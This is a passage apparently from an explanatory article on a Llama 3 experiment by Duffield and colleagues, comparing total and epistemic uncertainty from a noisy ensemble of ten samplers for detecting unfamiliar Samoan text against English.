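Their largest experiment is the Llama 3 test from the last section, in which sampling made it easier to detect unfamiliar text. The researchers had the sampler, a noisy ensemble of ten, complete 100 science statements in English and then in Samoan, a language absent from the fine-tuning data. They measured *total uncertainty*, which is how spread out the averaged prediction is, and *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of it that comes from differences between the members' predictions. The AUROC of 0.95 given earlier is for epistemic uncertainty, while the ensemble's total uncertainty reached 0.90. A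 single network trained with SGD provides only total uncertainty because it has no other members to compare with.

A single SGHMC chain did not give better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Duffield and colleagues suspect that it stayed around one peak of the posterior. If so, the separate runs were essential to the improvement. It is less clear whether the noise was also essential, because the main comparison doesn't include ten networks trained without it.
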